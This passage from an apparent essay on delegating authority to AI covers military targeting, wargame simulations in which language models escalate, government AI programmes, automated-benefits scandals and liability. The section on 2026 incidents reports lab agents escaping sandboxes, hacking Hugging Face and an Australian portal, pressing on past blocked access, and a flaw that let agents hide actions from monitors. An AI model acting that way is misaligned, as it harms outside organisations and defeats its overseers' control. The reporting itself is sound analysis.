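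The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October, so investigators' views on AI's role are known only through officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises their account. They said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

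No published account shows that AI chose the school by itself, or that people working without AI would have spared it. People could have made the same mistake with the same database. Before Maven existed, outdated records had led American forces to bomb the wrong buildings, including the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime, but that finding concerns the conduct of the United States rather than its software.

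If the officials' account is right, people approved the target without catching the error. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but didn't know enough about the target to have real authority. Removing their approval would have saved a little time but wouldn't have prevented the error.

Proper review of the 13,000 targets would have cost little compared with the war as a whole, on which the United States had spent at least $44 billion by October. At 340 targets a day, checking each one for an hour would have taken about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 125 shifts, but analysts could have worked them before the war, because the United States and Israel chose when to start it. Difficult targets may have needed more than an hour, and analysts would have needed access to the 2019 note.

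AI could also make these checks less work. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. After the attack, Palantir built tools to recheck intelligence for reasons to rule out a target. Such tools could make human approval more effective, so an army could delegate a wider range of tasks to AI without giving it more authority.

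### Whether faster targeting won the war

The targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign included more than 2,000 command posts and related sites and 1,500 air defence sites, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Destroying them probably made it easier for American aircraft to operate. In April, the White House announced a ceasefire and claimed the campaign had crushed the Iranian threat.

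The political result has been much less impressive. President Trump had called the war a "little excursion" that would end quickly. In October, the Associated Press's *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership* described a war nearing its eighth month with no way out in sight. By early December, 23 American service members had died and 871 had been wounded. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes without bringing strategic success. He compares counting targets to counting bombs in Vietnam, which was also a poor measure of progress.

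Destroying targets faster was not enough to decide the war with Iran. The United States had an advantage in the air, but Iran's government could lose many buildings and keep fighting, so the war did not end as quickly as the American president expected. A defender of fast targeting could concede this and still reasonably argue that no targeting system can rescue a war with unrealistic aims, and that more Americans might have died in a slower campaign. Nobody can know how the war would have gone without Maven.

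The United States had the more advanced AI, but it also learned from Iran's simpler weapons. It used LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that a small American company had copied from Iran's Shahed. The company won its contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later.

### Why armies can't use everything they buy

The United States has more money and better AI companies than almost any other country, yet its armed forces have struggled to adopt autonomous drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of barrier in his study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute. The table gives one of his examples for each.

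| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object recognition software that fits on small devices performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although some units had begun leaving the drones behind |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
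| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
| Industry | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times as much to build in the United States, where weapons can't contain Chinese parts |
| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI update in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat |
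| Human oversight | Pilots waited for permission to fire for about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Of these barriers, only the last is human approval. An army that abolished it would still have to build and test the drones, train people to use them and persuade commanders to trust them. Steckler expects human approval to be the tightest limit on armed autonomous systems once they are in use. But he recommends modernising oversight and testing rather than removing them, partly because soldiers won't use a weapon they don't trust.

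Under wartime pressure, Ukraine cut the time for testing and approving new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." This approach works for a cheap drone that a person steers, because little is lost if it fails and the unit can go back to what it used before. It would be a poor way to test a system that chooses its own targets near civilians or friendly troops.

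Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, explained such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost very little, but it required armed groups to change how they recruited and fought, and several long-established groups never adopted it.

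Horowitz's theory gives some support to the claim that militaries that delegate heavily to AI win. If rivals can't reorganise as quickly, a military that learns to use AI well may keep its lead even after everybody can buy the same model. Steckler adds that once a major war begins, it may be too late to catch up. But the leader's advantage in this case is its ability to reorganise. A military that handed more decisions to AI without changing its training, data and supply lines would gain little. Central Command, for example, had bought the software but had not yet connected the databases it needed.

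### When better prediction makes judgment more valuable

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They apply Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's distinction between predicting outcomes and judging their worth. When one part of a decision becomes easier, the other parts become more valuable, so if AI makes prediction easier, armies will need more good data and more human judgment to use the predictions well.

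Goldfarb and Lindsay expect good data and clear judgment to be scarce in war. Battles provide less data to learn from than business does because they are rare and differ from each other. The enemy also tries to make the data misleading. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and smokescreens, and US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Judgment is difficult because governments disagree about what they want from a war and change their minds during it. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can take over decisions where the data is good and the aims are clear, such as ordering routine supplies. They would leave people in charge where the data is poor and the aims are disputed.

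Minab fits this argument well. Maven could process information faster than any staff, so the accuracy of a single database entry mattered far more. An error that once affected one analyst's work could now quickly enter a strike plan with a thousand targets.

A supporter of heavier delegation can reply that people can exercise judgment before a weapon fires. A ship's captain does this by deciding when to switch on an automatic gun, and a general could similarly set the area, hours and kinds of target for an autonomous drone. Such judgment may be more valuable than ever even if no person approves each shot. AI may also get better at judgment.

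This reply works where people can describe a legitimate target in advance and the description stays true, as with missiles approaching a ship in open water. It works much less well in a city, where a school may stand on an old military site and people and vehicles move around. So Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reasons for keeping people responsible for the aims and the data, but their argument doesn't require a person to approve every action. The reply also doesn't show that an army gains by removing human approval from decisions it doesn't have to make within seconds, such as which buildings to bomb.

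### Language models in simulated crises

Governments can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so researchers have had language models play governments in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with the same model controlling all eight in each run. The models could choose among 27 actions, from talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. A developer's training choices can therefore greatly affect how an AI behaves in a crisis.

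In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, working in teams, and language models to manage the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but were more aggressive on some, and the differences depended on the model and its instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government might therefore be unable to make an AI adviser cautious just by instructing it to be.

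In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when losing.

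GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end and lost all of them. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated much further and won three-quarters of the time. This resembles the fear behind the argument from speed, that the side willing to act first and hardest will beat a more careful one. But Payne's models won by gaining territory in a game and had no real cities or citizens to lose. AI also made every decision on both sides, so the games can't show how a government that delegated would do against one that didn't.

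Simulations like these are good for testing how a change in design affects behaviour, because researchers can vary one condition and rerun the crisis. They can't show how often AI would start a war, because the models may treat the situation as fiction, and their training data includes novels and strategy books in which crises often end badly. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and models change within months.

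Wargames with human players suggest that speed itself can be dangerous. In a 2020 exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, experts played countries in Asia whose forces had many autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Delay has helped in some real crises. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba six days after learning of Soviet missiles there, and in that time several advisers who had favoured an immediate air strike changed their minds. In 1983, a Soviet early warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

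How long a government has to decide in a crisis depends partly on the weapons it has built. A country whose nuclear weapons are all in known silos may feel it has to respond to a warning within minutes, before an attack destroys them. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to find out whether the warning is real, because it could still retaliate after an attack. These submarines cost far more than software that retaliates automatically, but they let leaders decide for themselves without putting the country at a disadvantage against a faster rival.

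## Public administration, rulers and national economies

Most of a state's work is civilian, such as collecting taxes, paying benefits, issuing permits and awarding contracts. If AI lets a ministry do this work faster or with fewer mistakes, citizens gain, but foreign rivals do not directly lose anything. The state could still get ahead in the long run, because a cheaper and more reliable administration leaves money for other purposes and makes the country a better place to do business.

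### Minutes saved in the British civil service

In late 2024, twelve British public bodies gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day.

The figure for time saved comes from a survey of 7,115 users, not from timing their work. Users picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. People can misjudge such savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

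The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, examined its own staff more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 300 users kept a diary of the tasks they did with Copilot. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user threw the output away or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. The adjustment may be too harsh, since an extra task can still be useful.

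The evaluators also watched six people work with Copilot and five without it.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (1–5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, but the Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which users reported saving time on data analysis.

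The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it collected little data on this because measuring productivity wasn't a main aim. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk, so not all of the saved time went towards faster decisions. Copilot has improved since 2024, so a new trial might find larger savings. Neither evaluation tested giving Copilot authority to make decisions, because staff decided what to do with everything it produced.

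### Announcements in the Emirates and Albania

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would deliver half of its government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Taken literally, the plan would have AI act alone across much of the government.

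Later statements are more cautious. ANI's August article *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes an official as saying "Human leads, AI enables". The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in 50% of operations. An official who uses an AI agent to draft every letter but signs each one personally might count towards that target.

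Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Mohamed Roushdy, a technology chief at a local finance company, who thinks the 50% target is achievable if it includes simple, high-volume services that AI only assists. He expects problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Much of the programme is still being built. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 partners had joined FedAI, the shared platform on which ministries will develop and run their agents, by 27 November. People should be able to request government services through an AI assistant called Mira from March 2027. An AI system is also an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*.

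The UAE strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take, which would be a real gain if independent researchers could confirm it. But Sheikh Mohammed has said the government will judge performance partly by speed of adoption, so a ministry can look successful by installing agents quickly, even if its decisions get no better. Christiano has a similar worry about goals that are easy to measure.

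Albania has gone further, but only in name. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised public tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* explains that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so the appointment is largely symbolic. Rama denied that his government was delegating final decisions to Diella (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, 2026).

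A year later, Diella still had no clear role in tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for some procurement processes. In *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he rejects early suggestions that the process would be closed off inside Diella and says that anyone with concerns will be able to check it manually.

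Diella seems to get plenty of use as a chatbot. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* repeats an official claim that Diella has had more than 3 million interactions and helped issue 160,000 documents. These numbers don't show whether people got their documents sooner or whether the state spent less. Neither Albania nor the UAE appears to have published a comparison of services before and after introducing AI.

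Prosecutors suspect managers of the agency that built and runs Diella, Albania's AI minister, of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Kulveit and colleagues list freedom from bribery as an attraction of AI officials, but the people who choose, buy and maintain these systems can still take bribes.

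### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two older schemes show how much automated administration can cost a state. In 2015, Australia's government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and correctly reports no income while he claims benefits for the other half. The calculation spreads his A$26,000 over the whole year, so he appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and to owe money. The government expected people in his position to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

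Officials had previously examined such discrepancies one by one. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts based on averaged income would probably be unlawful without a change in the law, and from 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled against such debts. The government continued the practice until late 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

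A judge approving a settlement in 2021 found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that the government had forecast savings of nearly A$4.8 billion, but that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The governing coalition lost power in 2022, though for many other reasons too.

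The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013, it used a statistical model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model was trained on past cases and that one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the model's output did not explain the scores.

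People set the penalties. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. Some parents lost their homes. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and owes each at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister until 2024.

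Neither scheme involved advanced AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch model only ranked applications. A modern language model might have detected from the Australian man's payslips that he had no job in the fortnights in question. But ministers and officials chose the unlawful rule in Australia and the harsh penalties in the Netherlands, and a more capable AI following the same instructions would have harmed more people more quickly.

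Robodebt shows what can happen when a government removes human review and repeats one mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases. The Dutch affair shows that human review is not enough if the reviewer can't see why a case looks suspicious. Both errors lasted for years because benefit claimants can't take their business elsewhere. Klarna had a commercial reason to bring back human staff when its service got worse, but a ministry depends on courts, journalists and voters to force a correction. Until then, the money it wrongly collects may look like success.

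### Ruling with fewer people

A ruler may want to delegate to AI even if it makes the administration worse, because people can overthrow him. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as officers and ministers removed about two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

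Rulers also depend on people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, members of the elite Soviet unit Alpha refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check on power. They also warn that whoever builds the AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves. A ruler who replaces thousands of officers with AI might therefore depend on a few dozen engineers, any of whom could be more dangerous than a general.

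The best evidence on AI and political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. Because places that expect trouble may buy more cameras, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest, to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

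They also found that companies with these contracts later developed more software, including for commercial customers, and were more likely to export. A government's spending on control may therefore help its AI industry, giving it an advantage over other countries as well as over its own citizens.

The study supports the claim that AI can help a government stay in power. But the software only identified faces, and police officers still had to act on what it found, so the study doesn't show that a ruler can do without the police. It also measured protests, which unseat far fewer authoritarian leaders than coups do. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may even mislead autocrats, because people who fear punishment hide what they think, and an AI that learns from their behaviour can confirm the ruler's mistaken beliefs.

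Oil states offer an indirect test of whether rulers who need their people less also share less power with them. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that they became less democratic as they relied more on oil. It is therefore uncertain whether rulers who needed their people less because of AI would share less power with them.

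A ruler who is secure at home could also be stronger abroad. Caitlin Talmadge shows in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear coups often promote loyal officers over able ones and restrict training, which weakens their armies in battle. Machines that were both loyal and effective would spare rulers this choice, but no state has them yet.

### Why the inventor may not gain most

Competition between national economies is slower than war and harder to observe. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, when ordinary firms in many industries adopt it, which he says usually takes decades. Such technologies keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and need other inventions to go with them. Ding rejects the common view that a country rises by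 dominating the newest industries.

A country with an older AI model can gain more than one with a better model if it uses AI more widely. Suppose one country's AI raises productivity by 20% wherever firms use it, but they use it in only a tenth of the economy. The country's total gain is 2%. Another country's older model raises productivity by only 10%, but firms use it in 40% of the economy, so the total gain is 4%.

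Ding's main example is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemistry and made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes by the end of this period. America's strength was machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts for products such as sewing machines and bicycles. By 1907, American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. Ding credits American colleges and technical schools, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers while Germany excelled at advanced research.

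The United States had other advantages. The economic historian Gavin Wright argued in *The Origins of American Industrial Success* (1990) that its manufactured exports relied heavily on abundant minerals and other natural resources. Ding's theory is also based on only three industrial revolutions, and AI may differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. The country with the best AI could then extend its lead before other countries had put older versions into wide use.

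If Ding is right, national advantage depends on how widely AI is used across millions of workplaces. His theory gives no reason to think those workplaces must let AI act without human approval. It also implies that people with technical skills become more important, at least for the decades in which firms are still learning to use AI.

### Adoption in the United States, China and Europe

American and European firms report similar rates of AI use in official surveys. In late 2025, about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use AI less, so the United States may be ahead among firms of similar size. Rates within the EU ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in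 Denmark.

China publishes no closely comparable figure for firms. Estimates of how many people use generative AI allow a rougher comparison.

| Source and period | Who it counts | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | People of working age in the United States | 28% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | People of working age in France | 44% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | People of working age in Britain | 39% |
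| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | People of working age in China | 16% |
| China Internet Network Information Center, June 2025 | Everyone in China | 36.5% |

The two figures for China differ by more than a factor of two. Microsoft bases its estimate partly on data from its own products, and many people in China use local services that Microsoft can't observe. The Chinese agency relies on a survey and may count people who have tried a chatbot only a few times. China is far behind the United States if Microsoft's figure is closer to the truth, and ahead if the agency's is.

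The UAE came first in Microsoft's ranking, at 64%, and the United States came 24th despite having most of the leading AI companies. On Ding's theory, this low rank should worry American policymakers more than a rival's new model. But the ranking counts a teenager who uses AI for homework the same as an engineer who uses it to redesign a factory, although the engineer probably adds far more to national productivity.

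## Losses, liability and rules: what heavy delegators have paid

How much an organisation loses from an unreviewed mistake depends partly on who pays for it. Knight Capital paid for its own trading error, while Robodebt's errors first harmed benefit claimants. In 2026, agents at several AI laboratories broke into other organisations' computers, and both the laboratories and outsiders have borne the costs.

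### Break-ins by the laboratories' agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. They believe the agents guessed that the site might hold the answers to their test. One flaw exposed passwords and other credentials, and a second let the agents run their own code on Hugging Face's systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

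OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents tried to get into four government and university data systems in May and June during ordinary data gathering. When a site blocked them, they looked for another way in. On 18 June, before the Hugging Face breach, they got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached spending totals and some files that weren't public. At the time of the report, the authorities had found no sign that the agents saw patients' records. Australia opened a forensic investigation and criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify it.

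Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations since April, during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of these models ran on 15 systems. Meta said in August that one of its models had gone online by itself and hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

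Several of these incidents arose in testing or training, so they are only indirectly relevant to delegated business work. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, and the main model ran with reduced safeguards. A company that asks an agent to book hotel rooms takes a much smaller risk. The Australian case is more relevant to business because many office workers gather data from public websites. An employee who couldn't open a file would usually ask for access or give up, but the agents kept trying, a persistence that might be useful in another task.

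### What the incidents cost OpenAI

OpenAI has mainly had to give up time and reassign staff. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and shifted resources to safety. OpenAI said the pause in preparing models for release lasted two weeks. About a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems moved to security work that month, according to an unnamed source in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

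On 20 September, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company shelved the release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

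The two training pauses add up to about 25 days. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, releasing it 25 days late would mean a one-time loss of roughly $800 million. Meanwhile, OpenAI's revenue kept growing. The Business Times put it above $40 billion a year in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. The two estimates may not be comparable, but neither suggests that customers left. Investors also stayed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that found California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

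This revenue came from models that OpenAI had already released, so the cost of delaying later ones may not show up for months. OpenAI also lost less ground because Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Even so, the incidents have evidently not ended the laboratories' lead over companies that delegate less. They also didn't cause the rare, extreme losses that are possible. If an agent had deleted hospital records instead of reading health statistics, OpenAI could have lost far more money.

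An automatic halt might have limited the damage from the September escape at little cost, as it might have at Knight Capital. OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but California alleges that the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Such a halt relies on monitoring, however, which has weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

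### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it neglects safety and argues that every large developer faces such risks.

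OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 such incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and its suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion a year.

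A court could count violations differently. In 2020, a California judge counted each misleading communication as a violation when ordering Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for its marketing of surgical mesh. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. California also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models. An order that slowed every future test could cost OpenAI more than the fine, and it would not bind competitors. California's attorney general said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

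### Who pays for an AI's mistake

Businesses that use AI have faced much smaller claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but Air Canada's policy didn't allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

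The case suggests that a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its AI, but a C$812 loss gives it little reason to review each answer. If one in every 100 conversations includes a wrong answer that costs the company C$812, and a reviewer catches half of those, review is worth at most about C$4 per conversation. It would be cheaper to test the chatbot on the airline's main policies before letting it talk to customers.

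Liability can change whether review pays. In the earlier cost example, review cost 20 per task and prevented three errors in every 100 tasks. Suppose each error causes a loss of 1,000, but the firm bears only 300 of it. Review then saves the firm an average of 9 per task, less than it costs, so the firm drops it. Customers and other outsiders then lose an average of 21 more per task. If the law makes the firm pay the full 1,000, review saves it 30 per task, more than it costs, so the firm has reason to keep it. Competitors under the same law have the same reason.

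This works only if victims claim and the firm can pay. If one victim in four wins compensation, a firm that pays 1,000 per successful claim loses only 250 per error on average. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that courts should raise damages in proportion when wrongdoers often escape liability, which would mean 4,000 in this example.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) deals with firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose an AI makes an error costing 10 million once in 10,000 tasks, and review would catch half of these errors. Review would then prevent an average loss of 500 per task. But a company with assets of 100,000 can't lose more than that, so review is worth only 5 per task to its owners. A small new company could therefore drop review and undercut an established one, leaving others to bear most of the losses from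 its errors. Delegating more would give it an advantage even if its AI were no better.

A victim also has to know whose AI caused the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that identifiable people would own and AI would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the owners and hold them responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

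Arbel and colleagues expect competition in this system to reward control. An A-corp that gave wide powers to unreliable AIs would waste its money or lose it in lawsuits, and eventually fail. This reverses the usual selection argument, but depends on courts making A-corps pay for the harm they cause. The proposal would also make it easier to give AI authority over a whole company, since the law would recognise contracts that no person had approved.

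Insurance can weaken the effect of liability by turning a rare large loss into a regular premium. But in 2025, WR Berkley, Great American and other insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude losses caused by AI from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry about thousands of claims at once, because many of their customers may use the same faulty model.

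A firm without insurance for rare, very large losses must bear them itself, so it has more reason to keep human review. Other insurers have begun to sell policies for AI. If they charge less to customers who test and supervise their systems, a careful firm could recover part of what it spends on testing and supervision. But insurers can set these prices accurately only when they have data on enough past losses.

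### Laws that require a person

Two recent laws, one in the EU and one in California, limit how much authority organisations can give AI in some decisions. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the current dates for the EU's rule on human oversight, and *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (National Law Review) describes the Californian law.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
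|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses, including employment and credit assessment | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Employers may not rely solely on AI, and a person must corroborate a decision based primarily on it | 1 July 2027 |

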